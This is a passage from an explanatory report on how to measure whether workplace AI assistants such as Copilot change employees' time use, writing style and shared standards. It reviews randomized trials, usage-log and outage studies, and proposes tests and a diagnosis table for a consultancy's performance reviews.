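The largest randomized study of an office assistant tested Microsoft's Copilot. When Microsoft introduced Copilot in late 2023, each firm could buy only a few licenses, so Microsoft's researchers persuaded firms to allocate some of them by lottery. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reported results from 56 firms, and the trial eventually covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms. The trial ran for up to six months at each firm and recorded how long people spent on email,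 meetings and documents before and after the lottery.

Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced that by 1.3 hours on average, and the researchers estimated that regular users saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They detected no significant change in meeting time, the number of email conversations workers replied to or the number of documents they completed.

A revised analysis found a much smaller saving for users, about 17%, although the average for everyone offered access was still about 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email*. Most of the difference seems to come from who counts as a user. Researchers estimate the effect on users by dividing the average effect of access by the share of people who used the tool. An average of 1.3 hours becomes 3.6 if about 36% count as regular users,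 while an average of 1.4 hours becomes a little under two if 80% count as users.

The calculation also assumes that access had no effect on anyone who doesn't count as a user. Occasional users probably saved some time too, so the 31% figure is likely too high. A firm that runs its own trial should report the effect of access first, because that effect doesn't depend on how the firm defines a user.

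The researchers concluded that workers mostly changed habits they could change alone. Anyone can sort an inbox differently, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. People with Copilot became slightly more likely to arrive late at meetings or leave early, which is an individual choice. Shared documents fit the pattern less well, because regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner, from an average of twelve, while the researchers found no clear change for documents with a single author.

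An average effect of zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot significantly reduced meeting time at some firms and increased it at just as many. They suggest that better summaries might let one team hold fewer meetings and encourage another to move more work into meetings. If so, norms may have changed at some of these firms in ways that cancel out in the average.

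Two features of the trial make it poor evidence about shared norms. To protect privacy, the researchers saw records of activity but no content, so they couldn't tell whether emails had become blander. The lottery also gave licenses to individuals, and only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot. The researchers compared people above and below that figure and found no significant difference, but even in the higher group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it.

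The trial is strong evidence that an assistant changes how individuals spend their time, but it could hardly have detected any change in what a team regards as good work. If a new way of writing had spread through a team, it would also have reached members without licenses, so comparing people with and without licenses would not have shown it.

### When people choose how much to use the tool

Most firms already have usage records, so they may skip the lottery and compare heavy users with light ones instead. Microsoft's own reports make this easy because they sort staff into five tiers by their use of Copilot over twelve weeks, as *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes. A "habitual" user used it in at least nine of those weeks, and a "power" user also averaged at least 15 actions a week.

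A Microsoft Research study from August 2026 shows the difficulty of isolating the model's effect. It used difference-in-differences on Microsoft 365 activity records. According to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*, people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks (a threshold of only about one use per working day) performed 21.2% more actions in productivity applications and 7.1% more in communication applications after they adopted it.

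Comparing the change over time removes lasting differences between people, such as a habit of working fast, but not the effects of events that coincided with adopting the tool. An engineer who takes on a large report in March will edit more documents that month and may also turn to AI for help. The threshold adds a second problem, because the researchers could identify these users only by what they did after adopting AI. Someone who started using it and then had a quiet spring might never reach 100 uses, so the people left in the group would tend to be those whose work had increased.

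*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) partly addressed this problem by comparing each engineer's weeks of heavy AI use with the same person's weeks without it. The study followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and adjusted for time spent coding and in a web browser, in case heavy-use weeks were busier. In their weeks of heaviest AI use, engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) than in weeks without it. However, adjusting for hours may not account for differences in the type of work. If engineers use AI most when the work is routine, they might finish more in those weeks anyway.

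The same thing could happen at the consultancy. If managers use the assistant mainly for awkward reviews, the assisted reviews will be more guarded than the others, partly because managers are more guarded about awkward subjects. Comparing the two groups would exaggerate the assistant's effect.

A study's design can even change the direction of its result. CFOtech US reported figures from ActivTrak, which sells workforce-monitoring software, for 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their email activity rose by 104%, whereas time spent on email fell in the randomized Copilot trial. ActivTrak's figures cover other tools and workplaces, so both results could be accurate. But ActivTrak had no comparison group, and a rise that large would also appear if people tended to adopt AI when they became busier.

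### Strong and weak performers at Alibaba

Random assignment can also show whether a tool affects everyone the same way. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. The company randomly gave some of them an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

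On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change significantly. Whether a firm saw an improvement in service would therefore have depended on whether it looked at ratings or repeat contacts.

The researchers then split the agents into fifths by their pre-experiment ratings. Weaker agents gained most. In the top fifth, the assistant lowered ratings and increased dissatisfaction and repeat contacts. Agents handled several chats at once, and the strongest ones spent longer away from a given chat when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well, although the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

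For a study of drift, the important result is that the gap in ratings narrowed from both ends. At the consultancy, the average share of reviews that name a specific fault could stay the same while vague managers name faults more often and the frankest managers name them less often. The firm should therefore decide before the trial how to group managers, then compare managers of the same kind with and without the assistant. Just following last year's best managers would be misleading, because some of them were lucky in the reviews they had to write, and their scores would probably fall this year even without the assistant.

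The assistant also affected customers, who had never used it themselves. When their agents had it, customers wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies of agreement. A clearer diagnosis may have left them less to explain, so their norms may not have changed. Still, the consultancy could measure employees' replies to their reviews as well as the reviews. If the surveyor no longer writes back with her side of the story, the feedback has changed, but nobody could tell from the manager's text alone.

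Alibaba's agents worked independently, and 84% of its official customer-service agents were fully remote. One agent's assistant was therefore unlikely to affect another agent's work, which made the experiment cleaner, but shared norms would also have had little chance to spread.

### When management sets the norm

Employers often issue new instructions when they introduce new tools. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

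Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more productive than the rest. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate the general trend. Output barely changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. The company approached its target after ten months.

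Each code reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check, automated review came to cover more than human review did, and people increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same.

Management at this company had asked for twice as much code, the AI tools helped people write it, and reviewers had to get through it. Approving code without comment may have become normal as a result, so the AI tool's defaults are not the obvious cause. Another vendor's tool might have had the same effect. Management chose the new output target, so the target isn't value drift. The less thorough reviews are closer to drift, because the target didn't require them.

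He et al. couldn't estimate the effect of the order itself because it reached everyone on the same date, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of any other company-wide change that month. They also couldn't fully separate the effects of the two main AI tools, because developers had mostly used one before the order and the other after it.

The consultancy would have the same problem if it switched on its assistant in the same month that it told managers to finish all reviews within a week, because either change could shorten the notes. If it can't avoid introducing both at once, it could randomly assign its teams to four groups: assistant only, deadline only, both, and neither. If reviews shorten just as much in the deadline-only group, a different assistant won't bring back the missing detail.

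### Other AI tools, new managers and spillover

Even in a well-designed trial, the teams that don't get the assistant usually have other AI tools. CFOtech US reports that the typical organization in ActivTrak's data uses seven or more AI tools, up from two in 2023. Most participants in the Copilot trial could also use products such as ChatGPT. A trial therefore measures what the new assistant adds to the AI tools people already use.

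Hidden use of similar tools makes that difference smaller. Suppose everyone in the chosen teams uses the assistant, and it shortens their messages by 24 words. If a quarter of the people in the other teams use a tool with the same effect, the measured difference will be 18 words. An anonymous survey of both groups gives the firm a rough idea of how much it has underestimated the effect.

Managers can confound a study of the model's effect because they influence both how much people use AI and how people write. Gallup found that a manager's support is one of the two conditions most strongly associated with frequent use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) also examines the role of managers, using surveys of more than 30,000 US employees. A new director who encourages use of the assistant may also send back any message longer than a screen. In a simple comparison, that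 preference for short messages would appear to come from the assistant.

A lottery spreads such managers evenly across both groups on average, but with 40 teams it can still put three of them in the same group. The firm should record every change of manager during the trial. It can then recalculate the result 40 times, leaving out a different team each time. If the effect shrinks from −18 to −5 when one team is left out, the firm should find out what happened in that team.

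Senior staff can also affect both groups. Gallup reports that 51% of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees without management duties. If the consultancy's directors write their memos with an assistant, people in every team will read them and may treat their style as the firm's standard. The lottery would then show no difference between teams, even though the whole firm had changed.

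Such spillover biases an ordinary estimate toward zero, but it's also one way a norm spreads, so the firm may want to measure it. The firm can do this by giving the assistant to everyone in some teams, half the people in others and nobody in the rest, choosing both the teams and the people at random. It then compares people without the assistant in the half-equipped teams with people in the teams that have none. If their messages shorten to 106 words in the half-equipped teams and to 112 in the teams with none, working beside users accounts for about six words of the difference.

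Those six words would be stronger evidence than the −18, because the people involved had no assistant to write for them. The firm would still have to check whether they had secretly used another tool, and what they approve of in other people's writing.

### Giving teams different models or settings

If a firm compares teams that have an assistant with teams that don't, the result includes the effects of the time the assistant saves, the training session and the signal that management wants people to use AI, none of which depend on the vendor's defaults. To isolate the effect of the defaults, the firm has to compare teams that all have an assistant but with different settings.

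The consultancy could add a third group, whose assistant has the same model but also a system prompt with the house rules. Here is another invented result:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 118 | 112 | −6 |
| Assistant with house rules | 119 | 109 | −10 |
| Assistant with the vendor's defaults | 120 | 96 | −24 |

Having an assistant accounts for four of the 18 words, and the vendor's defaults account for the other 14. The firm could therefore prevent most of the change with a prompt.

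The firm can also compare this 14-word difference in finished messages with the difference between the two versions' raw drafts. If the raw drafts differ by 25 words, a little over half of that difference remains after editing. If the raw drafts differ but the finished messages hardly do, staff are already editing out the difference.

A trial with three groups needs more teams than one with two. With 13 teams in each group and the same assumptions as before, the smallest difference the firm could reliably detect would be about 19 words. Adjusting for the length of each person's messages before the trial could lower that to roughly 14 words, if earlier lengths predict later ones well. A firm that has already decided to adopt an assistant may do better to leave out the group without one and compare two settings across all 40 teams.

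A comparison between two vendors is harder to interpret because their products differ in speed, layout and much else besides the model. It also requires the firm to assign the products itself. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied a rollout at Microsoft in which engineers had Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It grouped together people who had used either tool during one week in January 2026 and compared them with people who had used neither. That can suggest whether coding agents raised output, but it can't show whether the two tools changed engineers' work differently.

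When a trial compares system prompts, staff should know that it is taking place but don't need to know which prompt their team has, so their expectations are less likely to affect the result. If the vendor updates the model during the trial, both groups receive the update on the same day. The firm should note the date and analyze the periods before and after it separately, because the new model may follow the house rules more or less closely.

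Swapping the settings between groups after six months can make better use of the same teams if the study measures features that people stop producing as soon as the setting changes. But if people have formed habits under the first setting, they will carry them into the second period, and the two settings will look more alike than they are. The firm should therefore base its main comparison on the first six months.

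## Telling whether employees' own norms have changed

A trial can show that a vendor's defaults changed the messages people send. To find out whether people's own idea of a good message has also changed, the firm has to look at what they write, approve and defend without the assistant.

### What aided text hides

Suppose two managers at the consultancy both send reviews under the headings Strengths, Areas for Growth and Next Steps. One has come to believe that professionals write this way, while the other thinks the headings are waffle and keeps them because the AI draft took one minute. Measuring the reviews can't show which manager's norms have changed, because the reviews look the same.

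Rewriting also removes much of what distinguishes one writer from another. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tested whether a program could still identify a message's author after an AI assistant had rewritten it. Rewriting substantially weakened the signs of authorship in messages between people, but had much less effect where the subject matter identified the author. A program might still recognize the surveyor's manager because he always writes about surveying, even if none of his style remains.

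*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* showed that editing an AI draft restores only part of a writer's own style. The 81 participants edited wedding vows, apologies and other personal texts, and their edited texts resembled other people's edited texts more than their own unaided writing. Yet they rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. The study may understate how much of their style they restored, because it compared each person's edited texts with only two unaided ones, written for different tasks.

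Many people barely edit AI drafts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion, then received AI versions to edit until these reflected their views. They changed the AI version only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. A manager who sends a draft unchanged may sincerely approve of it, or may not have thought about it much.

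### Regular writing without the assistant

The most direct test is to have managers write unaided at regular intervals. Every six months, between review rounds, the consultancy could repeat the invented-employee exercise suggested for its baseline, with half an hour for each note and no AI tools on the computer. The exercise would need two cases. Half the managers would get the first case in spring and the second in autumn, and the other half would get the reverse, in case one is easier.

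The firm then compares each manager's two notes. Suppose ten managers stop naming the missed deadline and two start. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If six stop and two start, the chance is 29%, so a firm with forty managers can miss a modest change.

A trial with patent lawyers offers a model for testing professionals this way. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is a registered plan for up to 350 lawyers to draft part of a patent and mark up two sample drafts, then repeat the exercise three months later. Expert raters would score the work without knowing who had used AI. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a later paper by Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' subsequent unaided work, but not junior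 lawyers'.

Unaided writing has weaknesses as a test of norms. Managers may take extra care when the exercise is staged, and they may write plainly without the assistant but still expect its style in official documents.

A worse note can also come from a lack of practice or effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people worked on mathematics or reading comprehension. People who had used an AI assistant for 10–15 minutes then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. A manager who writes a vague note unaided might still know that a good note names the Hadley report, but no longer have the patience to work out what to say about it.

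The consultancy should also avoid holding its exercise on an afternoon when managers have just drafted six reviews with the assistant, because the assistant may still be affecting their answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit of an AI assistant remained when people answered follow-up questions without it. The paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning, because the questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem.

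### Outages and planned pauses

During an outage, employees work without the AI, and nobody has to stage a test. The closest precedent for using an outage this way is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. That assistant dates from 2020–2021, before ChatGPT, and didn't write whole documents, so a current one could affect people's writing quite differently.

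Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and cut off some agents but not others. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much load it could take. When agents lost the assistant a month after getting it, they handled chats only slightly faster than before they'd had it. When they lost it after three months, they were clearly faster, even without its suggestions.

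This gain appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month. Agents who had often ignored them were no faster during outages, however long they'd had the assistant. This pattern is roughly consistent with learning, since agents who had merely copied suggestions should have slowed down again without them.

The estimates are noisy, though. Compared with before adoption, chats were about 15–25% shorter during outages and 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working. Losing a helpful tool shouldn't make anyone faster, so customers may have been asking about different problems during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility and note that outages weren't necessarily random.

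The outage data also cover only how long these chats lasted. An agent would count as faster after learning either to diagnose payroll problems sooner or to hurry customers along. The data are therefore evidence that agents had learned lasting ways to work faster, but they can't be used to tell whether agents' style or idea of good service had changed.

The study examined wording separately, using embedding similarity. Before agents had the assistant, the similarity between their messages and their own earlier ones was stable at 0.67. Afterwards, it fell by about half a standard deviation, and weaker agents' wording changed most. The similarity between weaker and stronger agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, halfway to the 0.67 similarity agents had to their own earlier messages.

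These messages came from agents who had the assistant, so some of the new wording was probably the assistant's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that customers may have raised different topics, and call this part of their analysis "only suggestive". A study of norms would need to compare how agents worded their messages during outages of the assistant with how the same agents worded them before they had it.

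People might write only a few emails and no reviews during an hour-long outage, so the consultancy can't rely on outages. It could instead switch the assistant off for routine client emails for one week every six months, with each team's week chosen at random. It would then compare the emails people wrote that week with their own older emails on similar subjects.

While the assistant is paused, staff may postpone awkward emails or use a chatbot on their phones. The firm can check for postponed emails by counting those sent the week after the pause, but it has to ask staff about chatbot use. It shouldn't pause the assistant during a review round, because employees would get worse feedback if their managers have lost practice.

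### What carries over into unaided writing and speech

Researchers have found the clearest carry-over from chatbots to people in the use of single words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time.

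The researchers chose at random which synonym each player would see, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people pick up words from each other to a similar degree. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect lasted beyond one session, and a player's saying "mug" for a few minutes doesn't mean that the player's views have changed.

Yakura and colleagues also searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation for words that ChatGPT used unusually often. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release. By early 2026 it had fallen to 15% below the expected level, perhaps because people had begun to associate the word with AI. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. Staff may therefore drop some of the assistant's habits on their own, especially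 the ones people joke about.

Evidence on whole texts is mixed. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students for a week of creative tasks. Those who had used ChatGPT were no longer more creative than the others when they worked without it on the seventh day and about a month later, but their ideas were still unusually alike.

Contractor and Reyes found no such convergence. They let about half of 211 undergraduates use AI while they studied a technical topic and wrote an essay. In the first essays, access to AI raised the share of text that a detector classed as AI-generated by 22 percentage points. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI, and the difference was gone. The essays of students who'd had AI were no more alike than those of the other students.

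These students had used AI for at most 35 minutes, and mostly to explain concepts. A manager who has the assistant draft all twelve of his reviews for three years gets far more exposure to its style. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people keep a model's style after using it.

AI writing assistants can change people's opinions as well as their wording. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of two experiments that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The researchers had 2,582 people write about societal issues, some with an assistant that suggested biased ways to continue a sentence. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed views closer to its position. The researchers biased the assistant deliberately, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary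 one affects opinions. No study cited here measured whether people's standards for a good workplace document had changed.

### Blind judgments of a good document

Because norms are shared, people may reveal them more clearly when they judge someone else's work. Before introducing the assistant, the consultancy could prepare thirty pairs of notes about invented employees. Each pair has one blunt, specific note and one smooth, vague note of the same length and layout. Managers choose which note they would approve, without knowing who or what wrote either one. A year later, they judge a mix of old and new pairs.

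The firm should also ask managers which note most of their colleagues would approve. A manager may privately prefer "The Hadley report was nine days late" but believe the firm no longer tolerates such sentences. If managers' own choices stay the same while their guesses about colleagues change, they may be following a norm that few of them want.

Marking up a draft, as in the patent lawyers' trial, gives more detail. If managers used to write "Which report?" beside "occasional challenges with timeline management" and now leave it unmarked, their expectations have probably changed.

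These judgments also help explain the unaided notes. A manager who writes a vague note but still rejects other people's vague notes has probably lost practice rather than changed his standards. If he writes a precise note himself but sends back a colleague's precise note as too harsh, his standards have changed but his writing habits haven't.

People's judgments can also change with practice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, first alone and then alongside a biased AI. The small bias they started with faded during the 150 rounds they did alone, and working with the AI then made their own judgments more biased. The consultancy should therefore include a practice round and preferably a comparison group without the assistant.

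The main weakness of blind judgments is that people are drawn to smooth prose. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred AI text after a single exposure to it, so a preference for the smoother note isn't evidence of drift unless it has grown since the first round. Some managers may also recognize the assistant's style and reject it because they dislike AI, whatever they think of the feedback.

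### Interviews about who owns the decision

Unlike a score, an interview can cover whether the manager considers the judgment in a review his own. The interviewer could ask the surveyor's manager who decided to call the late report a "challenge", what he left out, and how he would defend the sentence if she disputed it. He describes a decision if he says "I thought she'd had a hard year", but "That's how it came out" suggests that nobody made one. The interviewer should also ask the surveyor whose opinion she thinks she received.

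People remember such choices poorly, so a record of the writing session helps. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes 19 interviews in which people watched replays of themselves writing with an opinionated assistant and explained what they had been thinking. They had shifted from coming up with ideas to evaluating the assistant's. The consultancy could run similar interviews with volunteers who write reviews of invented employees, which would avoid recording managers as they write real ones.

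Even with a replay, people can't report an influence they didn't notice. Only 15 of the 496 people in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed the chatbot's unusual choice of words. Scientific American reported that participants in the biased-assistant experiments tended not to notice that their views had changed, and that warning them before or afterwards didn't prevent the shift. Managers also have a reason to claim every judgment as their own, because admitting otherwise makes them look careless. Interviews can help establish how people make decisions, but a person's claim that the model hasn't changed their thinking is weak evidence that it hasn't.

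### Whether polishing affects dissent

An employee who objects to a decision may ask the assistant to make the message more diplomatic. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) suggests from its headline that this discourages dissent. The studies it describes measured other things:

| Study, as the article describes it | Finding |
|---|---|
| Changqing He and colleagues, 203 service employees | Employees more aware of AI made fewer suggestions and safety warnings, partly because they felt insecure in their jobs |
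| Qingjin Lin and Lyuqi He, 319 hotel employees | Awareness of AI encouraged speaking up among those with supportive managers and an eagerness to learn |
| Shiqi Wang and colleagues | With an algorithm as manager instead of a person, staff were readier to voice analytical concerns but not emotional ones |
| Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, 1,100 participants | Medium to high AI assistance made people doubt a writer's sincerity |
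| Enzhu Dong and colleagues, 500 US workers | Employees spoke up more where the organization listened, and better AI didn't have that effect |

Cardon and Coman's result is the most relevant to polished messages, but it is about how people see the writer. None of these studies, as described, gave only some employees an assistant and compared how often and how clearly the two groups objected.

Röttger and colleagues' study comes closer because its readers rated the same person's opinions with and without AI help. On scales of 0 to 100, AI-assisted writers seemed 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry, and their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer. AI polishing might therefore make an objection firmer as well as calmer, rather than simply silencing it. But the participants were writing about public issues for strangers who had no power over them.

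The consultancy could test this by giving staff a scenario in which an imaginary director wants to send a client a survey containing a subcontractor's bad data, and asking them to reply to the director. A randomly chosen half of them would have the assistant. Two readers would record whether each reply says the data are wrong and asks the director to wait, and several real directors would say what they'd do if they received it. A later exercise without the assistant would show whether any difference between the groups persists. Because objecting to an imaginary director takes no courage, the test can show how people word an objection but not whether they would send it to a real one.

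### When convergence is an improvement

All these tests can detect a real change in employees that the firm ought to welcome. Software that suggests good replies may spread good practice, and weak performers who start to write like strong ones may just have learned their job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results support this view. The assistant's suggestions drew on top performers' conversations, and weaker agents' style became more like theirs. Customers became more polite, and the share of chats in which they asked for a manager fell by nearly a quarter, from about 6%. Contractor and Reyes also found a benefit that lasted after students stopped using AI. Those who'd had it still scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test a week later.

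Convergence can also remove harmless habits. About 80% of the support agents worked in the Philippines, and the study measured how closely their English matched a native American speaker's. In one example from the study, wishing a customer a "blessed day" is grammatical but uncommon in the United States. Agents who dropped the greeting could raise their fluency scores without serving anyone better. The best agents also began following more of the AI's suggestions, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly.

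Some convergence in writing has little to do with language models. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to guess authors' native language or variety of English from research abstracts. One model's accuracy fell from 73% for papers up to 2015 to 63% for papers from 2023–2025. Most of the decline had already appeared in papers from 2016–2022, when machine translation was improving, and the later drop wasn't statistically significant. A firm that finds its staff writing more alike may be seeing the latest part of a long trend.

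If Bate and Lloyd are right that values lie in what people do, then learning a better way to write feedback also changes values. So learning and drift both change values, and the firm has to tell them apart by asking whether it would choose the change. Four questions help it decide.

The firm should check whether anyone chose the change, by looking for a person who had the authority to make it and knew about it at the time. Buying an AI assistant doesn't count as deciding that employees should stop saying outright that a deadline was missed. If there was no such person, the change counts as drift for now, though it may be a good one.

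**Do the affected people endorse the change when they see it?** The firm should show old and new notes to employees as well as managers. It would be better to point out the specific difference, such as "These notes no longer include your explanation", and ask whether people accept it than to ask only which note they like, because people may choose text whose effects they dislike. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, but many still chose AI text that did so. In a second experiment with 669 writers, warnings about such effects had no reliable influence on their choice.

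**Does the new norm serve the firm's stated value?** If feedback is meant to tell employees what to change, a more pleasant note that leaves the surveyor unsure what to change fails this test, even if she and her manager both prefer it.

**Who is worse off?** Notes can improve on average while frank managers write worse ones or employees lose the chance to have their side recorded. Going back to the old style can also hurt some people. In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers were much more likely to take AI-assisted writers for native English speakers, and AI raised the apparent confidence of the least confident writers most. A manager who writes English as a second language might reasonably resent a rule that takes this help away.

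When the answers conflict, the firm should give more weight to a practice's purpose and to what has been lost than to whether employees prefer it. Suppose managers now record one strength in every review. Nobody planned this, but employees find it useful and managers still record faults. The firm should adopt the practice openly and write it into its guidance. If managers have instead stopped mentioning faults such as late reports, the firm can keep the practice and have them record those faults again.

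### Combining the three findings

A changed norm won't necessarily change back when the firm corrects the software. Managers may need to discuss a few contrasting notes, agree which ones are good enough, and practice writing the central judgment themselves before they open the assistant.

The assistant can help if it asks questions instead of supplying answers. Contractor and Reyes looked at six experiments that steered learners toward using AI to support their own work, and in four of them, learners' later unaided scores rose. In their own study, only 9% of the AI users had relied on it purely to do the work for them, but those students' advantage in essay quality was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. These results give the consultancy a reason to have the assistant ask "What happened, and when?" and let the manager write the first draft.

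The table compares one review round with the same round a year earlier. "Model" includes the product and its settings. "Norms" means the unaided notes and blind judgments combined. "No" means that any change was too small for the firm's tests to detect. The diagnosis is the first explanation to check, because the same pattern can have more than one cause.

| Model changed? | Aided reviews changed? | Unaided norms changed? | Likely diagnosis | Response |
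|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No detectable drift | Keep the records and repeat the tests next year |
| Yes | No | No | The house prompt or managers' editing absorbed the vendor's change | Log it, and ask whether managers now spend longer correcting drafts |
| No | Yes | No | Managers rely on the assistant more, or someone changed the house prompt | Check the prompt log and how much managers edit; require a dated event before drafting |
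| Yes | Yes | No | The vendor's change altered the reviews but not what managers think is good | Correct the prompt or settings, rerun the forty tasks, and reissue reviews that left out a serious fault |
| No | No | Yes | Managers may have adopted a style the assistant already had, or a new director or another tool changed their norms | Compare unaided notes with the assistant's drafts and with teams that don't use it, then ask the four questions |
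| No | Yes | Yes | Growing reliance may have changed the norm, or a new norm may have changed how managers use the assistant | Find out which changed first; keep any improvement, and have managers practice naming faults unaided |
| Yes | No | Yes | The norm probably changed for a reason other than the vendor's update | Compare the dates, and interview managers before blaming the vendor |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The update may have started a change that has spread to people | Correct the software first, agree on good notes with managers and employees, and test unaided writing again in six months |
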